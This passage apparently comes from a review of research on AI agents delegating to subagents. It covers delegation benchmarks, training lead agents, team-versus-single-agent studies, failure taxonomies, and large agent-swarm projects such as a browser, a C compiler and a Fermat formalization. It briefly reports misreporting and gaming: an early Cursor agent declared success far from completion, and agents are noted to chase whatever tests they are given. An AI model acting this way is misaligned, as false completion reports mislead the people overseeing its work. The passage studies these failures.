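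Lead agents given only a list of model names chose the best model in 14.2% of the scored delegated calls, compared with about 10% expected from a random choice among ten other models. Adding profiles compiled from public claims and rankings to the instructions lowered the figure to 7.5%, while adding measured success rates raised it to 20.8%. The agents did best, at 29.5%, when they could look up those same measurements with a tool instead of having them in their instructions. Some models also favoured their own maker's products. GPT-5.5 chose another OpenAI model 3.7 times as often as chance would predict, although that figure is based on only 52 calls.

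Across 23,375 runs, none of the four ways of providing information changed the average score for final quality by a statistically significant amount. The main reason is probably that the agents seldom delegated. Their highest average was 0.41 calls per task, on question answering, and they made almost no calls in customer service. The lookup tool also made them delegate less. Agents with the tool made 122 calls, of which 29.5% (about 36) were well aimed, while agents that had only names made 339, of which 14.2% (about 48) were.

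An evaluation of delegation has to record how often an agent delegates, to whom and with what effect, as well as the final score. The final scores alone would have shown no difference between these set-ups, and they could have meant that the agents chose badly, that they chose well but too rarely, or that the choice did not matter. Scoring only the choices would have shown a doubling in skill, even though the user gained nothing from it. In *MS-Eval*, results changed even in many runs without any delegation.

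Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation would have raised average scores by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the type of task. They assume that the whole task goes to the model with the best record, and that this model succeeds at its usual rate. Much of the estimated gain comes from weak lead agents such as MiniMax-M2.5, which would rise from 17% to 80% on the question-answering tasks. An owner could get much of that gain by giving the task to a stronger model from the start, so the estimate shows little about the value of splitting a task well.

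### Training a model to delegate

Ordinary text contains few examples of one agent briefing another, so developers have begun to train models to do this. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high reward. *Kimi K2.5* calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning.

Moonshot trained only the lead agent. The subagents were fixed copies of the model from an earlier point in its training, and the lead agent treated their reports like any other tool result. Moonshot chose this arrangement because the final answer doesn't show how well each subagent did, so training them all on it would have rewarded some bad work and punished some good work. To save computing power, the lead agent was trained with small subagents first and larger ones later.

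Its reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (starting subagents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first term counters what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the lead agent falls back on doing everything itself. The break-even rule suggests that this happens because the agent writes poor briefs early in training, so q is low and delegating does worse than working alone. An agent rewarded only for results would learn to avoid delegating before it had learned to do it well. But a reward for starting subagents can lead the agent to start dozens of them with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the result counted.

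The practice tasks also encouraged the model to split up work, though they didn't tell it to use subagents. Many required searching a large number of independent sources, which a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit. Moonshot measured that limit in critical steps, so an agent that split a task evenly could do more work within it. According to the Kimi announcement, the trained model can direct up to 100 subagents.

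On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the team scored 79.0%, compared with 72.7% for the model working alone, and cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find, the team raised the score from 60.6% to 78.4%. But a single agent that discarded its old context when it ran out of room reached 74.9%, so most of that gain does not require a team. It is also unclear how much each reward contributed. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, points out that Moonshot published too little about its data and experiments for others to reproduce the training.

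Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a simpler method in *SearchSwarm* and published more of it. They began with a small research model, Tongyi DeepResearch, and a harness that let it send work to subagents. The model never delegated, even though the instructions encouraged it to, so they trained it to imitate examples of good delegation from other runs in the same harness.

The harness required each brief to explain why the subtask mattered, what the lead agent already knew, what remained uncertain and which approaches had failed. Subagents had to cite a source for every important conclusion, and the lead agent kept all decisions about the direction of the research. These rules helped even without training. On 200 BrowseComp questions, the larger model DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with only a tool for calling them, and 57.7% with the full rules.

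For some of the training examples, Lan and colleagues paired a strong lead agent with a weaker subagent and kept only the lead agent's side of each run. The subagent's unreliable reports forced the lead agent to plan more deliberately and check more carefully, which was the behaviour they wanted to teach. They kept only runs that ended in a correct answer, and removed those with invented citations or repeated identical searches.

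Training raised the small model's BrowseComp score from 43.4% to 68.1%. On that test, more than 70% of the lead agent's tool calls went to subagents, and many of the rest opened pages the subagents had cited. Training also made the model better at doing research alone. With subagents switched off, it scored 52.0% on the 200-question set, compared with 43.5% for the original model, so delegation accounts for only part of the gain. Other groups have trained small models to direct larger ones, but here the same model served as both lead agent and subagent.

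Both projects trained models mainly on searching and reading tasks, where subtasks rarely depend on each other and the final answer is easy to grade. Neither shows that a model trained this way would split a 200-file program well.

### Splitting until each part can be verified

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a lead agent should delegate work only after splitting it into parts it can verify, using methods such as automated tests or formal proofs. They call this contract-first decomposition. *DelegateEval* (2026), a method for evaluating platforms for personal service agents, adopts the principle and concludes that a planner must decide in advance how it will show that each part is complete.

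The failures in *MS-Eval* support the idea. A rule against passing on unverified results would have stopped the faulty workload summary before three other agents built on it. But Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments with their framework, and it has several difficulties.

Smaller parts are easier to verify, but each one needs its own brief and its own check. Suppose the lead agent could do the earlier part itself with 60 units of effort, and divides it into three equal pieces of 20. If a brief still takes 8 units and a check 12, delegating a piece takes as much effort as doing it directly, even before counting the subagent's work. A part can therefore be too large to verify, while the pieces it divides into are too small to be worth delegating. Delegating the pieces makes sense only if briefs and checks also take less effort as the pieces shrink, as they do when one set of tests covers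 hundreds of similar files.

Splitting a project into smaller parts also creates more connections between them, and the fault in Anthropic's game application was in these connections. Two hundred files form 19,900 possible pairs. The dependency graph shows which pairs exchange data, and each of those needs a joint test that no single subagent's contract covers.

A task that depends on judgment can't be reduced to parts the lead agent can verify. For example, the lead agent may have to choose how the translated program should represent errors. It can delegate listing the options, counting the places each would affect and measuring each one's speed, and it can verify all three results. But neither these results nor further splitting will settle which option would give the owner the most maintainable program. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people can disagree about subjective work even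 with a precise marking scheme, and that some errors emerge long after everyone has accepted the result. They propose deposits, a period for objections and panels to settle disputes. These measures would determine who pays for a bad result, but a panel would have no better way to judge quality than the lead agent had.

The lead agent can keep such decisions for itself, as the *SearchSwarm* harness requires, or refer them to the owner. It can also make them easier to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter limits for work that nobody can undo, and the same reasoning supports trying a doubtful choice on a small scale first. An agent that translates five files in both styles before starting on the other 195 can compare the styles in use and switch with little rework, though the trial doesn't prove either style right.

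## When a team of agents does better than one agent

The break-even rule compares costs part by part, but an owner usually has to choose between one agent and a team before the work is divided into parts. Results so far differ widely. In *MS-Eval*, five of the eight models succeeded more often when they could use subagents, and two succeeded less often. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons for such differences in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, first released as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They varied the model and the structure of the team while keeping the prompts and tools the same.

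### Five structures on six benchmarks

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted the benchmarks in five structures:

- Single agent: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: a lead agent directs three subagents over up to five rounds.
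- Decentralised: three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer.
- Hybrid: a lead agent directs subagents that can also send each other some messages.

One model was no longer available for two of the six benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and structure.

Kim and colleagues say they gave every structure the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this. A single agent could take at most ten steps, while three subagents could take up to 45 between them. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), but single agents had about three times as many successes per token, which suggests the teams used about three times as many tokens. A larger budget would have favoured the teams, so it cannot explain why they did no better on average.

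The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the relative change when a team did the work instead. On Finance Agent, for example, a centralised team raised the rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
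| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software faults | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
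| WorkBench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |

Over all the benchmarks and team structures, the average change was −0.3%.

The records of individual runs explain the two extremes. A question in Finance Agent may call for regulatory news, company filings and an analysis of operations, none of which depends on the others. A single agent researched these one after another and covered too little, while a centralised team gave each to a different subagent. In PlanCraft, each action changes the conditions for the next. A single agent could do the whole job in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting the item. A centralised team split this work unnecessarily, with one agent researching the recipe, another checking an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third doing the crafting. The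 messages between the agents used up tokens that they could have spent on reasoning.

Independent teams came last on five of the six benchmarks, probably because nothing in that structure catches a mistake before it reaches the final answer. In centralised teams, where a lead agent combines the work, errors from overlooking something already established fell to 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Kim and colleagues also estimate that independent teams multiply errors by 17.2 and centralised teams by 4.4. These multipliers measure extra work visible in the logs. The difference in results was much smaller, with teams failing at most about 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

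### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that the better a single agent already does, the less a team adds. To find where the benefit ends, they fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the success rate in each of the 260 combinations from the model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. Two of its terms give the effect of adding agents:

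effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × z

Here z is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero when z is about 0.17 (0.040/0.236), which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. The formula predicts that more agents help below that rate and do harm above it.

The exact level is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone would put the crossing point anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 rests on only six benchmarks, and it lost statistical significance (p = 0.105) when Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results within each benchmark. The single agent's success rate remained significant as a separate term, but this only shows that scores are higher on tasks that single agents find easier. That would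 be true whether or not teams helped, so it doesn't confirm the threshold, as Kim and colleagues take it to. Another term that remained significant gives better support, because it indicates that the structures that amplify errors most lose more ground as the single agent improves.

The researchers tested the threshold with eight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases. Their scores give the same figure, 15 of 16 cases, if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four team structures beats the single agent. The exception is GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which scored 65% alone and 70% in a decentralised team.

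This test was easy to pass. Each score comes from 20 tasks and has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a single agent that had an unlucky run would probably lose to at least one of four equally able teams. The 16 cases were also among the data used for the final regression. For an owner who had to commit to a centralised team in advance, the threshold would have been right in 12 of the 16 cases. It would have correctly ruled out a team in all seven cases above it, but a team did better in only five of the nine cases below it. A single agent's high success rate is therefore a fair reason not to build a team, but a low one is little help in predicting whether a team would do better. For example, single agents score almost the same on Terminal-Bench and Finance Agent, but a team did better on one and worse on the other.

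### Newer models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 rose from 45% alone to 48% in its best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. GPT-5.2 scored highest alone and gained least from a team, as the threshold implies. The full regression was less accurate here, predicting that the hybrid would be best for all three models when it was best for none. It had correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations held back from fitting.

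The general pattern should hold for later models, since an agent that succeeds 95% of the time leaves a team only five points to gain. The 45% threshold probably won't hold, because it is close to the average single-agent score in the study, and different tasks might well have produced a different number. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot trained to delegate, already gained from a team on WideSearch even though it scored 72.7% alone. The published version of the study describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a structure, not a universal law. Stronger models will also score above any fixed threshold on today's tasks, but people will then give them harder ones.

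The evidence on team size is thinner. Most teams in the study had three working agents. In a trial of teams with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from expanding a centralised team beyond five. Kim and colleagues estimate that turns grow with the number of agents n as (n + 0.5)^1.724, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns. They conclude that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too little of the budget left to reason well.

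That limit depends on the budget staying fixed as the team grows. *WybeCoder* (2026), which describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, compares starting a second copy of a system with giving the first more computation. Starting a second copy became better after about 1,200 model calls for a team that split each proof into subgoals, and after about 22 for agents working in sequence. A proof checker can verify each subgoal separately, which few other tasks allow. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with around eight agents, though token use does not measure how good the applications were.

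Coordination also changes quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Eighty agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes, but few became part of the game, often because they conflicted with one another. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 managed to both share files and merge their work, but all the games, including theirs, were bad.

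### What the extra tokens buy

Anthropic reported a much larger gain from its 2025 research system, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 directed subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system scored 90.2% higher on an internal test than Opus 4 working alone. This is a relative gain, so if the test has a maximum score, the single agent scored at most 53% of it. The system did best on questions that divide easily. When asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team split up the search and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

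The teams also used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, or about 15 times as many as a chat, so the comparison mixes the effect of teamwork with that of extra computation. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in its BrowseComp results, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought this to 95%. This correlation doesn't show that one agent with four times the tokens would have matched the team, because a single agent might fill its context window, while each subagent has its own.

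Anthropic's system used some of the tokens to work faster. Running three to five subagents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%. It wasted others, as when early versions started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic then wrote limits into the lead agent's instructions: one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research.

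A team can also waste the lead agent's attention. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a programming session in which four subagents worked at once. Three finished within about 12 minutes, while doing the work in sequence would have taken about 25. But two of the four had to learn the same part of the program separately. When the lead agent checked on progress, its tool copied a subagent's entire log into the lead's context window, adding tens of thousands of tokens that stayed there for every later decision. Garg now keeps tasks together if they require the same knowledge. This was a single session, and nobody measured the effect of each problem.

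### Comparisons at equal computation

To separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computation, researchers give the single agent a comparable amount of computation. It can use this to reason for longer, or to answer the same question several times and take the most common answer. *PACE* (2026) pools several hundred such comparisons. Teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a single agent that answered once, and 5.1 points below one that answered several times. When the comparison controlled for reasoning tokens or steps, teams were 1.2 points behind. One earlier study supplied half of the comparisons with an agent that answered once, and weighting every study equally shrinks that gap to one point. On average, teams do about as well as single agents or slightly worse.

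Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use information theory to explain why one agent can outperform a team. A message from one agent to another cannot contain more information about the problem than the sender had, and usually contains less. An agent that sees everything and uses it perfectly therefore has an advantage over a team with the same number of reasoning tokens. Their experiments with three model families, on questions that require combining several facts, mostly supported this. By the same reasoning, a team should catch up when the single agent uses its context badly or when the team uses more tokens. The first is likely on very long tasks, and the second was true of Anthropic's research system.

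The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answers from one agent at comparable computation, and a method that combines several models' answers scored 2.7 points higher. *PACE* classifies the control for computation as incomplete because the researchers compared overall budgets instead of matching them for each question.

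In a search for software vulnerabilities, Anthropic gave 45 agents running Mythos Preview a shared forum and 15 open-source projects. The team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the team's finds were outside the core code that the independent agents were limited to. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per vulnerability. They had only 12 finds in common, so running both would have found more than either did alone. Much of the team's advantage seems to have come from its freedom to choose where to look, and a single agent with the same freedom might have done so too.

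### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied traces, the full records of teams of agents at work. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems without deciding beforehand what kinds of failure to look for. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each. Three of the experts then independently labelled 15 traces, in rounds of five, and revised the definitions of the failures after each round. Their agreement reached 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the definitions to all 1,642 traces from seven systems. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

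The result is a list of 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The percentages are shares of all the failures found.

| Category | Share | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), ignoring an assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
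| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Most of these failures can happen to an agent working alone. The two that most clearly need a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, account for under 3% of the total. Cemri and colleagues did not label the failures of single agents on the same tasks, so the shares don't show how many of the failures come from working as a team.

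The design of a team of agents affects how well it performs. ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, produced a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess, because its reviewers made only superficial checks. Adding a check against the overall goal improved ChatDev's success rate by 15.6% with the same model, and clearer roles improved it by 9.4%.

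The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Later work has applied the same categories to stronger models, though not on the same scale. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) finds that, across three models, wrong checking is the category that best separates failed runs from successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash it appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, and with Kimi K2 in 83% and 43%. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, identifies wrong checking and ignoring another agent's input as the leading causes of failure. The second was rare in the original data. The mix of failures depends on how the agents work together. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of the original failures, such as restarting the conversation, disappear when each agent has a separate owner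 and private information, and new ones take their place.

The failure labels may be unreliable. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different models disagreed about the detailed causes of failure even when given identical outputs and definitions. Broad findings, such as the importance of checking, are therefore more reliable than the exact share of failures assigned to a particular cause, such as 6.8% or 7.4%.

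Cemri and colleagues conjectured that better models alone would not remove these failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one supporting result from agents that diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, in which the main kinds of failure persisted from weaker models to stronger ones. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports that, among eight models, more capable ones were not reliably more cooperative, even when they were instructed to help and helping had no downside for them.

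In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running most Claude models chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, while groups running Mythos 5 did so in about 85%. The better model closed most of the gap without any other change to the team, but the groups still did worse than a single agent with all the facts.

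## Projects run by hundreds or thousands of agents

Most teams in the controlled comparisons had only three or four agents, but during 2026 several companies put hundreds or thousands of agents on a single project. Nobody gave one agent the same job with the same amount of computation, so it is unclear how much the extra agents helped. The companies' accounts are more useful for understanding how so many agents can share work, which arrangements failed, and how much people had to contribute. In the largest runs, the developers isolated the agents from outside systems and monitored their actions.

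### A web browser

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, announced that its agents had built a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the project, had started with one agent. He asked it for a detailed plan and then repeatedly told it to keep going. According to Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases*, the agent lost track of its work and often stopped and declared success when it was far from finished.

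Lin then tried several agents with equal roles. They shared one file, in which each could see what the others were doing and claim a task. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents couldn't change it at once. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without it. Lin estimates in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents did only as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Lin replaced the lock with a rule that rejected an update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, since none of them was responsible for the whole browser.

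Separate roles worked better, though finding the right ones took several attempts. At first a planner set out the work, an executor assigned it to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was needed. The slowest worker held up every round, and the plan could not change when workers discovered something new. Lin then let the executor do the planning as well. It now had to plan, assign, review, edit and merge, and it would stop at random, do the workers' tasks itself or announce that the project was complete.

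In the final design, planners write no code. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and can give part of it to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and has no contact with other workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report on the work done, any problems and any departures from the plan. The planner can revise its plan after each report without waiting for the rest.

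Strict quality control slowed the system down. Lin had added an agent to check and combine all the changes, but hundreds of workers had to queue for it, so he removed it. He also dropped a rule that every saved change had to be free of errors. Under that rule, a single typing mistake could stop the whole project while many agents tried to fix it at once. When workers could leave small errors for others to repair, the number of errors stayed low and steady. Lin still thinks such a project needs a round of repairs before release.

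The main run lasted about a week and produced over a million lines of code. About 2,000 agents were working at the peak, according to Willison's interview with Lin (*Wilson Lin on FastRender*, 2026). Nobody could steer them during a run, but Lin rewrote their instructions between runs. He also gave them the official web standards and reference images of correctly displayed pages. Gaps in the instructions had large effects. Agents told to implement the standards spent their time on obscure features, and because nobody had forbidden existing libraries, they used them for parts they should have written themselves. An early version had a structure that could not have grown into a full browser, which Lin blames on his specification.

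The software developer Simon Willison tried the browser soon after the announcement. Its automatic checks had been failing and it had come without build instructions, but Willison got it to run once Cursor fixed these problems. It displayed pages legibly and mostly correctly, with some misplaced icons and badly styled buttons. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, did not work because an agent had switched it off while others were still writing that part. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes a basic browser that a skilled engineer built within days of this by steering one agent throughout a three-day project. It had 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's. The two browsers did not have the same features, but the comparison suggests that much of Cursor's code was unnecessary for the result.

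Cursor later measured how much its harness mattered. In Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, an old and a new version of the system each had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual alone. Both versions ran with the same models, and Lin graded the results on a large set of queries that the agents did not know about. After four hours, the new version scored between 73% and 85%, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%.

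With the model Grok 4.5, the old system saved 68,000 changes in about two hours, but more than 70,000 of its attempts to combine work ended in conflict. It also built three separate SQL packages, because planners unaware of each other had designed the same component. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Its planners make the design decisions themselves, record them in shared documents, and are not allowed to assign two parts that settle the same question. When two workers' changes clash, a third agent resolves the conflict. Lin does not report repeated runs, so the scores could partly reflect luck, but a seventyfold difference in conflicts is hard to explain that way.

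The choice of models mainly affected the price. A run with GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, while one with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Both eventually passed every test.

### A C compiler

Locks did work for a team of 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes this February 2026 project, which he ran without a lead agent. Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, chose the next obvious problem and claimed it by adding a small file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git, which tracked versions of the code, accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to choose something else. Each of these locks covered only one task, whereas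 Cursor's twenty agents had all needed the same lock.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. Unsupervised agents work to pass whatever tests they are given, so a faulty test leads them to solve the wrong problem. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes. The agents had no sense of time and would run tests for hours, so he gave them an option to run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent kept the same sample from run to run so that it could notice when it had broken something, and the samples varied between agents so that together they covered all the tests.

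This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix. Then the agents began compiling the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, which had to work as a whole. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so each agent could look for different bugs in different files. Finding pairs of files that worked separately but failed together took a further search.

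The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most suites. The compiler was not ready to replace GCC. Its output ran more slowly than GCC's with all optimisations turned off, and it could not build every program. It relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still unreliable. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these defects, but new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. A compiler built by the previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed large test suites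 but could not compile any large real program.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalizing the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians skip obvious steps and cite earlier results, but a formal proof has to contain everything that is not already in a library of formal proofs. The main library for Lean, Mathlib, covers only a small part of mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community project to formalize the theorem in 2024, and people expected it to take years.

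In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents completed the proof in 11 days, and Anthropic published it in September. The agents ran on an internal model roughly as capable as Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion tokens. Earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents in those attempts made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from them.

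The team succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng had designed with colleagues at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group behind it, describes its key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The tree is a dependency graph like the one for the 200-file program, except that the agents build it as they work. An agent that cannot prove a statement directly can split it into smaller ones, and any agent can ask the platform which unproved statements are ready to work on. The platform therefore stores the state of the project outside every agent's context window. It also keeps statements and their proofs in separate files, which speeds up checking and keeps agents from editing the same files. Each statement has a description in ordinary language, which helps agents find and reuse what others have proved.

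Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says people wrote only one line of Lean, which stated the theorem, and contributed no mathematics. They did encourage the agents and sometimes set priorities, as when Peng asked the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents also drew on earlier human work. They followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another formalization.

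Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but an agent can waste days trying to prove a false statement. Other agents therefore usually examined a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. Agents also corrected one another's plans. On the third day, one agent gave up its approach after another pointed out a mistake in it. On the fourth, an agent noticed that a lemma (an intermediate result) estimated at a few days' work depended on a theorem estimated at months. Other estimates were far too long. On the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but the agents finished it that evening.

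The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib. Lean accepted it with no assumptions beyond its three standard axioms, and two independent programs also checked it. One of them confirmed that the agents had proved the theorem as stated in Mathlib, not an easier variant.

The agents discovered no new mathematics. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard calls the result uninformative about mathematics but very informative about what formalization can now do. He also told Anthropic that proofs written this way are now robust enough for others to build on, which would help people check the many proofs that AI systems produce. The Fermat proof still needs work before Mathlib would accept it. The method does not always require a large budget. In a smaller trial, agents running on three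 personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem with Prove2Me. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The same theorem with a thousand agents

Anthropic then repeated the project without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of that model, finished in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier team, and their proof was a seventh as long. People still gave them a good deal to start from:

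- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description
- a one-sentence sketch of the classical route
- the definitions that the statements use
- 47 lemmas that the earlier team had already proved
- 19 automatic reminders during the run, which told the lead agent how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going

Anthropic also chose the hierarchy. It told the lead agent to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to ask the lead when a task was unclear.

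Anthropic gave each agent its own virtual machine because, in earlier trials, more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to be stopped or restarted. The thousand agents exchanged work through Git and a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. A database can process many simultaneous updates without letting one overwrite another, so these agents, unlike Cursor's, did not have to manage locks themselves. A grader checked each proof they submitted to the shared code.

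An ordinary database was therefore enough to replace Prove2Me's record of the project. But the experiment does not show how much the platform contributed, since the model, the number of agents and the starting material all changed at once. The milestones probably helped a lot, because choosing statements that are true, provable and useful for the final theorem had been a large part of the earlier team's work.

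Each agent in the second team also seems to have had less to do. The team produced about two billion tokens, or 70,000 per agent per hour. Even if the "dozens" of agents in the first team had numbered a hundred, each would have produced more than three times as many tokens per hour. The later agents may have spent much of their time waiting for others to prove what they needed, or for Lean to check their files. The second team was about nine times as fast as the first, but it had at least ten times as many agents and a better start.

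### The Navier–Stokes equations

OpenAI's largest project had to find a new proof, not formalize a known one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that it can. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth outside force, can speed up without limit in a finite time.

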